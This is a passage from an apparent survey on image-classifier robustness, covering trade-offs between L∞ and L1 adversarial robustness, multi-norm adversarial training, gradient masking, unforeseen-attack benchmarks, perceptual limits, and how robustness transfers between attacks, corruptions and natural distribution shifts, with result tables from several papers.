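The second and fourth rows describe the same distribution, so no classifier can tell these images apart. If a classifier labels 70% of them as 1, it is right on 70% of the images in the second row and 30% of those in the fourth. The same holds with the classes swapped. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore always add up to 100%, and stronger attacks within the same limits can only reduce the total.

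The theorem states that the average error rate under the two attacks is at least 1/2 when the L∞ limit is 2η (0.1 in the example) and the L1 limit is 2. No classifier can therefore have a better average than one that gives every image the same label, which has an error rate of 1/2. The bound also holds when the strong feature sometimes has the wrong sign.

These limits are just large enough to reverse the features. With an L1 limit of 0.5 instead of 2, a classifier that used only the strong feature would resist both attacks, and the trade-off would disappear. Tramèr and Boneh stress that real images are much more complicated than this task. Real images may contain features that withstand both kinds of change, so the theorem does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable for them. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial features that share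 some properties with those in the artificial task.

A second theorem gives a similar result for L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. Moving the weak features around does no harm because they are interchangeable, but a shift can hide the strong feature among them. The lower bound on average error approaches 1/2 as the number of possible positions for the strong feature grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 such positions.

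### Training against several perturbations at once

Combining specialists does not automatically solve the problem. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one perturbation, may be robust to neither. They and others have instead trained a single network against several attacks. There are three main methods:

1. *Worst case.* Run a separate attack of each type on every training image, and train on the result with the highest loss.
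2. *Average.* Run the same attacks, and train on all the results.
3. *Multi steepest descent (MSD).* Run one search that considers all the types at every step.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, introduced MSD. The best step depends on the norm, so MSD tries an L∞, an L2 and an L1 step, projects each result back to within that norm's limit, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The next step starts from there, so the search can switch between perturbation types, unlike separate searches, which each stay within one norm's limit throughout.

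Tramèr and Boneh tested the first two methods on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 4/255 in L∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in L1. *Union accuracy* is the share of images that a network labels correctly under every attack, so it can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack type.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
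| L∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Worst case | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Transfer between L1 and L∞ attacks was uneven. Training on L1 attacks gave 53.4% accuracy against L∞ attacks, while training on L∞ attacks gave only 16.4% against L1 attacks.

Both combined methods had much higher union accuracy than L∞ training alone, and higher than L1 training alone. Compared with the networks trained on one type, worst-case training lost 5.3 percentage points of accuracy against L∞ attacks and 3.7 against L1, while average training lost 6.9 and 5.4. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Without any trade-off, union accuracy could have reached 66.2%. The test used 1,000 images, which is too few to say confidently that worst-case training is better than average training.

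Both combined networks fitted the training images perfectly, so the losses appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features that resist both attacks. Running an attack of each type also means that the computation needed to generate attacks grows in proportion to the number of types.

On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues limited perturbations to 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the simpler combinations. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) later tested L1 attacks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* and found that an MSD network labelled 81.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary network of similar size. Defending against all three norms at these limits therefore lowered clean accuracy by about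 13 points.

### Masked gradients on handwritten digits

Combined training did much worse on handwritten digits, even though they are an easy dataset. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against one norm at a time, with limits of 0.3 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. Under the norm they were trained against, these networks had accuracies of 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% respectively. The worst-case network, trained on the most damaging of the three perturbations for each image, had a union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks) of only 52.4%.

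Gradient masking was partly responsible. The network trained on L∞ attacks scored 78.1% under PGD with an L2 limit, but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the first layer, which had learned to respond strongly only when a pixel's value exceeded a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7.

Most pixels in these images are background, with a value of 0. An L∞ attack limited to 0.3 cannot push them past the lower threshold, so the network resists it. An L2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but until it does, the strong filters have a gradient of zero, which gives PGD no information about which pixels to change. The networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholding, so training on PGD attacks can lead a network to mask its gradients for some norms.

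Maini and colleagues later reported 58.4% union accuracy for MSD at the same limits, while the earlier approaches reached at most 42.1% in their tests. Tramèr and Boneh had measured a higher figure, 52.4%, for their own network, so differences in training or attack strength also affect these comparisons.

### Mixing two perturbations

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who chooses one type of perturbation for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attackers who mix two types, for example by rotating an image up to half the permitted angle and then adding an L∞ change of up to half the permitted size.

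For a linear classifier, mixing attacks bounded by two different norms gives an attacker no advantage over using the stronger attack alone. Halving each attack's limit halves its effect on the score, so the two half-strength attacks together change the score by the average of their full effects, which cannot exceed the larger effect. This does not hold for rotations and translations, because they move features instead of adding to them.

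The results agreed with this analysis. On CIFAR-10, mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered the worst-case network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of another network, trained on both, from 65.7% to 56.0%. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. So a network can resist each of two perturbations and still fail against a combination that uses only part of each limit.

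### L1 attacks on networks trained under other norms

Shirian and colleagues compared L1 attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The table shows how often two attacks, an L1 version of Auto-PGD and SLIDE, changed the label of an image that the network had classified correctly. Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE to change many pixels per step because ordinary L1 steps change only one and make slow progress.

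| Dataset and L1 limit | Network | Training | Auto-PGD success | SLIDE success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 | ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 96.0% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | PreActResNet-18 | L1 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | PreActResNet-18 | MSD | 12.1% | 12.8% |
| ImageNet, 20 | ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 89.0% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet, 20 | ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 63.5% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, 20 | XCiT-S12 | L∞ | 20.8% | 6.0% |

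The MSD network was nearly as hard to fool as the one trained only on L1 attacks, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 81.7% compared with 87.1%. Across the whole test set, including images that the networks got wrong without any attack, the L1-trained network was right on about 80% of images under its stronger attack, and the MSD network on about 71%.

On ImageNet, L∞ training seems to have transferred to L1 attacks, since the XCiT network was fooled much less often than the two ordinary ones. The networks have different designs, which may explain part of the difference. Tramèr and Boneh found little transfer from L∞ to L1 on CIFAR-10, but their L1 limit was about 19 times larger relative to the number of values in an image. The difference between the two attacks on XCiT also shows the risk of testing with only one, since SLIDE alone would have suggested that the network was almost immune.

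Shirian and colleagues then limited how much the L1 attacks could change any single value. Ordinary networks remained easy to fool. In all 18 combinations of network, dataset and attack, the attack kept at least 95% of its success under some cap of 32/255 or less. On the L∞-trained XCiT networks, Auto-PGD kept that much of its success only when its changes were uncapped. This would be expected if L∞ training protects against small changes spread over many pixels but not against larger, concentrated ones. SLIDE did not need large changes to fool the ImageNet XCiT, but it succeeded on only 44 of 731 images.

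### Recent results against several norms

Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all of the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks, called experts, and adjusts how much each contributes for each image. The experts come from a path between the parameters of trained networks.

| Method | Union accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Union accuracy on ImageNet-100 |
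|---|---|---|
| MSD | 15.21% | 35.84% |
| ERMC | 15.86% | 37.52% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 18.23% | 39.65% |

The method's clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 73.58%. It leads ERMC, an earlier method, by only two to three points, which a stronger attack could erase. An attack also has to account for how the system chooses between experts, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble showed.

Another method, *S2O* (2026), adds a training penalty based on the network's weight statistics. Combined with an earlier multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh, it reportedly gives the highest union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of perturbation limits. The first set is 2/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, and the second is 8/255, 1.5 and 12 in the same norms. Neither set matches the one Maini and colleagues used, so union accuracies from different papers often cannot be ranked against each other.

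### Attacks that the defence has not seen

Training against several known attacks does not prepare a network for every new one. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks meant only for testing. It includes the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and adds three that partly cover the image with fog, snow or striped patterns called Gabor noise.

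The search adjusts the new patterns to fool the network. For snow, it changes the brightness and direction of the flakes. The resulting snow was lighter than heavy random snowfall but caused more errors.

The benchmark compares a network M with networks trained against the same attack A:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the accuracy of M at each of six limits εₖ, and ATA is the best accuracy that training against A achieved at that limit. If the six accuracies add up to 200% for M and to 400% for the networks trained against A, the score is 50. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six attacks. The table shows results for some of the 48 networks, trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

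| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training on L∞ or L2 attacks clearly improved robustness to the six unseen attacks. But raising the L∞ limit from 4 to 32 improved the L∞ score while lowering mUAR by a quarter. Clean accuracy fell by only about a sixth, so a general loss of accuracy probably does not explain the whole decline in mUAR. Training with the higher limit seems to have specialised the network to L∞ attacks at the expense of robustness to the others.

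Among these networks, the one trained against L2 attacks with a limit of 2,400 had the highest mUAR, at 50.7, about half of what training directly against each attack would achieve. Kang and colleagues found it hard to improve on this result by adversarial training on more attacks. The measure may slightly favour L2 training because one of the six test attacks is L1, which resembles L2 more than L∞ does.

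*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests CIFAR-10 networks against a wider set of twelve attacks, including colour changes, snow, and wood-grain and kaleidoscope patterns. It reports both average accuracy and union accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly under every attack. A network that does well on average could still fail completely against one attack, which would reduce its union accuracy to zero.

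A new attack can also be an old one with a looser limit on part of the image. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) allowed larger changes in the background, where people are less likely to look. In one experiment on ten ImageNet classes, they trained a network on L2 attacks with a limit of 2, then tested it with a limit of 2 on the object and 20 on the background. The attack defeated such networks, which is unsurprising given such large background changes. Training on the two-part attack made networks more robust to it, while robustness to ordinary PGD stayed about the same or improved.

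### Limiting perceptual distance instead of a norm

A change that people can't see should not alter the label, whatever its norm. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Cassidy Laidlaw and others therefore replace the norm with LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look by the distance between a neural network's internal responses to them. Perceptual adversarial training is the usual adversarial training, except that the attack searches for the worst picture within a set LPIPS distance of the original.

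A limit on LPIPS distance can allow small changes in brightness, colour and position at the same time. Laidlaw and others conclude that LPIPS closely approximates how people perceive differences between images, and that their training method generalises to unforeseen attacks.

Tests by Shirian and colleagues illustrate why a norm can be a poor guide to appearance. In L1 attacks on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, they capped each change at 4/255 while keeping the L1 limit the same. The success rate fell only from 89.4% to 85.5%, but the median LPIPS distance fell by 68%. The researchers caution that a lower LPIPS distance does not prove that people would find the changes harder to see.

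LPIPS also depends on a neural network, so its distances may not always match human perception. An attacker might find a change that is obvious to people but has a small LPIPS distance, or use one that people tolerate but that has a large LPIPS distance, such as heavy snow. Perceptual training would not necessarily protect against either.

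## Transfer between adversarial, corruption and natural-shift robustness

How well robustness carries over between adversarial attacks, corruptions and images from new sources depends on the direction of transfer. Adversarial training raises accuracy under some corruptions and lowers it under others, while training on corrupted images leaves a network about as easy to attack as before. Neither method improves accuracy much on most photographs from new sources.

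### From adversarial training to corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained ResNet-18 networks to classify ImageNet images as birds, dogs, insects, primates or fish. They trained one network normally and four others on adversarial images, generated with FGSM, PGD or variants of these that target the class the network considers least likely. The L∞ limit on the perturbations varied at random from about 1/255 to 13/255.

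They tested the networks on ten types of image change, chosen to be common, harmful to accuracy and largely unrelated to one another. The robustness score is accuracy on the changed images divided by accuracy on the clean images, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

| Change | Ordinary training | Training on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
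| Periodic artefacts | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Sideways or vertical shift | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Because the mean did not change, Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The separate scores suggest instead that adversarial training has large effects that happen to cancel. The mean also depends on which changes are included. They kept only one noise and one blur, since robustness to one noise or blur carried over to the others, while ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs. If the extra ones behaved like the two in the table, counting them would raise the mean from 0.83 to 0.88 and make adversarial training look helpful. The score also hides any loss of clean accuracy,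 because clean accuracy is its denominator.

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. They trained several designs both normally and adversarially, using an L∞ limit of 4/255 for the adversarial training. They measured corruption robustness by mean corruption error (mCE), which is calculated relative to a fixed baseline and is better when lower. Adversarial training raised the mCE of ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 84.7 and that of ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, from 44.6 to 59.3. The vision transformer ViT-B was an exception, and its mCE fell from 65.7 to 63.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that transformers of this type have fewer built-in assumptions about images, so training on adversarial images helps them as other augmentations do.

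Much of the damage probably reflects a general loss of accuracy. Adversarial training reduced ConvNeXt-L's clean accuracy from 84.3% to 78.1%. An ordinary ResNet-152 with 78.2% clean accuracy has an mCE of 69.3, ten points worse than the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L. The comparison is rough because the two designs differ, but it provides no evidence that corruption is unusually harmful to adversarially trained networks of a given accuracy.

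### Why noise and contrast have opposite effects

The usual explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely less on fine detail (high spatial frequencies), which blur removes and noise hides. Liu and colleagues filtered fine detail out of each picture and found the narrowest band of low frequencies from which a network could still label it correctly. Adversarial training reduced the average width of this band from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50 and from 28.5 to 21.3 for ViT-B.

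Fog and contrast loss mainly affect the gradual changes in brightness across an image that networks trained on PGD attacks depend on. Yin and colleagues found in their frequency experiments that these networks were less robust to changes in contrast, and Taori and colleagues later found the same.

The size of the differences between pixels may matter too. Suppose an animal is 20 brightness levels lighter than its background. Reducing the contrast to a fifth leaves a difference of 4 levels. An attacker who can change every pixel by 8 levels could reverse a difference that small, so a network trained against such attacks has learned not to rely on it. Low contrast would then be especially hard for adversarially trained networks, whatever the frequency.

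### From one corruption to another

Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on single corruptions from ImageNet-C and on small sets of them, drawing a corruption and a severity at random for each image. They then tested the networks on 38 corruptions. This count includes some corruptions twice, once applied directly and once saved as a JPEG file, because JPEG compression alone can change a network's accuracy considerably. Most of the networks were robust only to the corruptions they were trained on.

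The main exceptions are corruptions that damage an image in similar ways. In the five-animal experiment, training on Gaussian noise raised the score on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) from 0.79 to 0.98, and training on motion blur raised the score on defocus blur from 0.61 to 0.90. Laugros and colleagues' 2021 study of overlap extended this group to pixelation and JPEG compression, which also damage texture.

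Training on a variety of changes is the other exception. Laugros and colleagues trained networks on nine of their ten changes and tested each on the one left out. The score on Gaussian noise rose from 0.81 to 0.83, and the score on brightness from 0.94 to 0.97. These gains are small; a network trained on all ten changes scored 0.96 on Gaussian noise. AugMix and PRIME achieve larger gains on unseen corruptions, though some of their alterations, such as PRIME's random filters, resemble the test corruptions.

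### From corruption training to attacks

The network trained on all ten changes had a mean robustness score of 0.97 on them, but it was barely more robust to adversarial attacks than the ordinary network. Under white-box PGD, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.42 for the one trained on PGD attacks. Under transferred attacks, it and the ordinary network both scored 0.73.

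Stronger corruption defences do no better. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two leading CIFAR-10 methods from RobustBench's corruption table against perturbations with an L∞ limit of 8/255. "Shifted images" is the average of the results on corruptions and on natural shifts.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Robust accuracy on ordinary test images |
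|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% |

This fits the relation between noise and distance that Ford and colleagues described, in which a network can label nearly every noisy copy of an image correctly and still misclassify a version that an attacker could produce.

### From altered images to new photographs

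Taori and colleagues tested whether any of this progress on altered images carries over to unaltered images from new sources. Their 204 ImageNet models included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with a robustness method and 30 trained on far more data. The 213 test conditions covered corruptions at each severity, stylised images, PGD attacks and seven natural-shift tests.

When each model's accuracy on a shifted test set was plotted against its accuracy on the matching part of ImageNet, with both axes on a log-odds scale, the ordinary models fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for practically all the variation between models on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet, and, on two sets of video frames, 95% (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) and 83% (YTBB-Robust). Networks as different as AlexNet and EfficientNet follow the same line, so newer designs do better on new photographs by about as much as their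 higher ImageNet accuracy predicts.

A defence that made a network robust to natural shifts would lift it above the line. Very few defences did this, and among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on much more data and rose only one or two percentage points. The best known of these, an EfficientNet-L2 trained with Noisy Student, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line.

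Taori and colleagues also checked whether models that resist altered images tend to lie above the line. The table gives the correlation between the two, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Natural-shift test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
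| YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Corruption robustness predicted results on video frames moderately well, perhaps because video often contains motion blur and compression. On YTBB-Robust, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised accuracy by 6.3 points, and training on images with Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. Neither gain appeared consistently on the other test sets.

Accuracy under some single corruptions, including brightness changes and Gaussian blur, tracked natural-shift robustness better than average accuracy across all corruptions did. But networks trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur did not do substantially better on new photographs than their standard accuracy predicted. Good results on these corruptions may therefore reflect some other property that also helps with natural shifts.

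### Where adversarial training helps with natural shifts

Neighbouring video frames look nearly identical to a person, but a network may label them differently. Taori and colleagues tested networks on a labelled frame and up to 20 similar frames around it, counting a network as wrong if it failed on any of them. This resembles an adversarial attack restricted to changes that a camera recorded. Adversarially trained models scored above the line fitted to standard models, by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

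Adversarially trained ResNet-50s lost less accuracy between clean and worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, but they were usually not more accurate on the worst frames. They scored 8.5 points lower on average on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 points lower on those of YTBB-Robust, because their lower clean accuracy outweighed the smaller drop.

The benefit is clearer on restyled images. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, an adversarially trained network with feature denoising (layers that smooth its internal responses) was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than the same network without the defence. DeepAugment combined with AugMix, which uses no attacks, was 11.2 points above the line, so some augmentations help too.

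The ARES-Bench results for ConvNeXt-L show both sides. The third column gives results for adversarial training on ImageNet, and the last for ordinary training after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes.

| Test set | Ordinary | Adversarial | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.3% | 78.1% | 86.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 74.2% | 66.2% | 77.1% |
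| ObjectNet | 27.1% | 17.7% | 30.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 41.3% | 14.1% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet-V | 22.0% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 53.5% | 59.4% | 64.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.1% | 45.1% | 49.9% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on renditions and sketches and lowered it on every other set, including ImageNet-V, which shows objects from viewpoints chosen to cause errors. ResNet-50 followed the same pattern on most sets, but it lost about a point on sketches and gained 2.5 points on ImageNet-A, where the ordinary version had scored almost zero. The frequency explanation fits these results as well. Adversarially trained networks rely less on fine texture, which sketches and paintings lack, but an unusual viewpoint also changes an object's outline.

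The large differences in the ImageNet-A row partly reflect how the set was made, because its makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

### Larger and more varied training data

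Pretraining improved ConvNeXt-L on every test set in the table, by 2.9 to 18.5 points on the shifted ones, and lowered its mCE from 44.6 to 36.3. For ViT-L, a larger vision transformer, average accuracy over ten test sets (with 100 minus mCE as the score on ImageNet-C) rose from 35.4% to 57.4%. That comparison exaggerates the benefit for robustness, because ViT-L trained on ImageNet alone was weak even on clean images, with 75.2% accuracy.

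Varied training data probably helps in two ways. First, if the training images already include sketches, toys and odd viewpoints, a test set of sketches isn't much of a shift. Second, a background or texture that predicts the label in one source often doesn't predict it in another, so training on many sources favours features that work in all of them.

More pictures from the same source don't have this effect. Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, and on 125, 250 or 500 of its classes. Accuracy changed, but the networks stayed on the line. A huge dataset isn't always enough either. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images was slightly below the line, although Noisy Student, which used the same collection, was above it.

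CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, rose much further. Its training is contrastive, meaning that the network learns to score each picture's own caption above the captions of the other pictures in the batch. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, so it needs no training on ImageNet. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared more than 200 models and counted a model as robust if it had at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted images. "Artificial shifts" are noise, blur, compression and computer-made restyling.

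| Model | Captions in training | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept, natural shifts | Share kept, artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | yes | 6.6 billion | 85.7% | 97.3% | – |
| ALIGN | yes | 1.8 billion | 76.4% | 98.2% | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | yes | 400 million | 75.5% | 93.8% | 67.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | no | 300 million | 88.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | no | 300 million | 85.2% | 66.2% | 70.9% |

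Only the first three met the standard for natural shifts, and no model met it for artificial ones. CLIP's advantage was therefore limited to images from new sources. On artificial shifts, CLIP kept a slightly smaller share of its accuracy than a similar transformer trained without captions.

A model can keep a larger share of its ImageNet accuracy than another without being more accurate on natural shifts. Multiplying each share by ImageNet accuracy gives about 71% on natural shifts for both CLIP and the Noisy Student network. CLIP loses less partly because it never adapted to ImageNet's particular photographs and labels, so it has no special advantage on them to lose. BASIC also has higher absolute accuracy on natural shifts, at about 83%.

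Feuer and colleagues conclude that robust models need four things: contrastive training on captions, more than 400 million training samples, a large network and enough training. But the three models behind this conclusion had all four, so the evidence can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures. One of their comparisons has the same limitation, because it is between two networks that differ in both data and method. One was trained on 12 million captioned web images and the other on part of ImageNet. Both had about 36% accuracy, but the first kept 72% of it under natural shifts and the second only 27%.

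Alex Fang and others made controlled comparisons in 2022, some using ImageNet photographs with their original captions. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from more varied training images, and that captions and the contrastive loss added little or nothing. The 2025 comparison by Zimmerli and colleagues is consistent with this, since DINOv2-G, which made the fewest errors in their tests, was trained without captions.

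Li, Hong and colleagues found that large pretrained models can still lose an advantage quickly as a shift gets stronger. Training the models further on that shift made them more robust in general.

Pretraining does little against adversarial attacks. In ARES-Bench, it made normally trained vision transformers somewhat more robust and normally trained Swin transformers less robust, and both remained far below adversarially trained networks. When used to initialise adversarial training, pretraining mostly saved time. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, a Swin-B scored 57.4% when pretrained on ImageNet-21K and 57.3% when trained from scratch. Starting from CLIP's image network lowered a ViT-B's score from 49.7% to 42.8%.

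### Attacks on shifted images

Standard tests of robust accuracy attack images from the same source as the training set. Li, Wang and colleagues instead attacked shifted images, using the kind of perturbation each network had trained against. They tested 706 models on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and on eight natural shifts, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. To keep the computation manageable, they used MM5, an attack that gives results similar to AutoAttack's but runs about 32 times faster.

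| Training and attack | Average fall in robust accuracy | Predicted ceiling on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 0.5 | 20 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, L∞ limit of 4/255 | 27 points | 43% |

These averages give corruptions and natural shifts equal weight. The paper's headline figures, falls of 18, 31 and 24 points, also include unfamiliar attacks on ordinary test images. Some shifts caused much larger falls than average. For CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell by 38 points on renditions (CIFAR10-R), 32 on low-contrast images and 30 on foggy images.

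More robust networks lost more percentage points of robust accuracy. The 2023 WideResNet-70-16 fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, while a small network trained with a fast one-step method fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. Li, Wang and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. However, the WideResNet kept a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% compared with 58% for the small network.

For most shifts, the relationship between robust accuracy on ordinary test images and robust accuracy on shifted ones was again almost perfectly linear. Croce and colleagues had found such a line earlier, but Li, Wang and colleagues point out that it came from 39 models of two related designs and three CIFAR-10 shifts. The ceilings in the table come from extending the newer lines to 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images. This extrapolation holds only if future methods follow the same trend, so the ceilings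 describe the limits of current training methods, not of classifiers in general. Gains transfer least to fog on ImageNet, where ten extra points of robust accuracy on ordinary images bring only about one point on foggy ones.

The line fits poorly for noise, fog and contrast, and a network can fall far below it. One network trained with HAT, an adversarial training method, lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images also contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. A good score on ordinary test images would not have revealed this weakness.

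Extra training data, newer architectures and larger networks all raised robust accuracy on shifted images. But a ResNet-18 trained with both multi-norm adversarial training and a technique for generalising across data sources had a robust accuracy of only 26.2% on shifted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 30.2% for the same architecture with plain adversarial training.

### Gains and losses by type of defence

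The table compares each defence with ordinary training or an ordinary network of similar design. The first column covers white-box attacks at the limits RobustBench uses, unless noted otherwise.

| Defence | Adversarial perturbations | Corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Gain | Gain on noise and blur in some tests; loss on contrast and fog; often a loss overall | Gain on many restyled images; loss on most new photographs and viewpoints |
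| Augmentation | No change | Gain, largest on corruptions similar to the training alterations | Mostly no change; gain on some renditions and video frames |
| Biological front ends | Gain at very small limits; almost no change at the usual ones | Small gain on average; loss on weather for EVNet | Little change: a small gain on renditions and a slight loss on sketches for EVNet |
| Large-scale pretraining | No consistent change | Usually a gain; no clear extra benefit from captions | Gain, largest with very large and varied web data |
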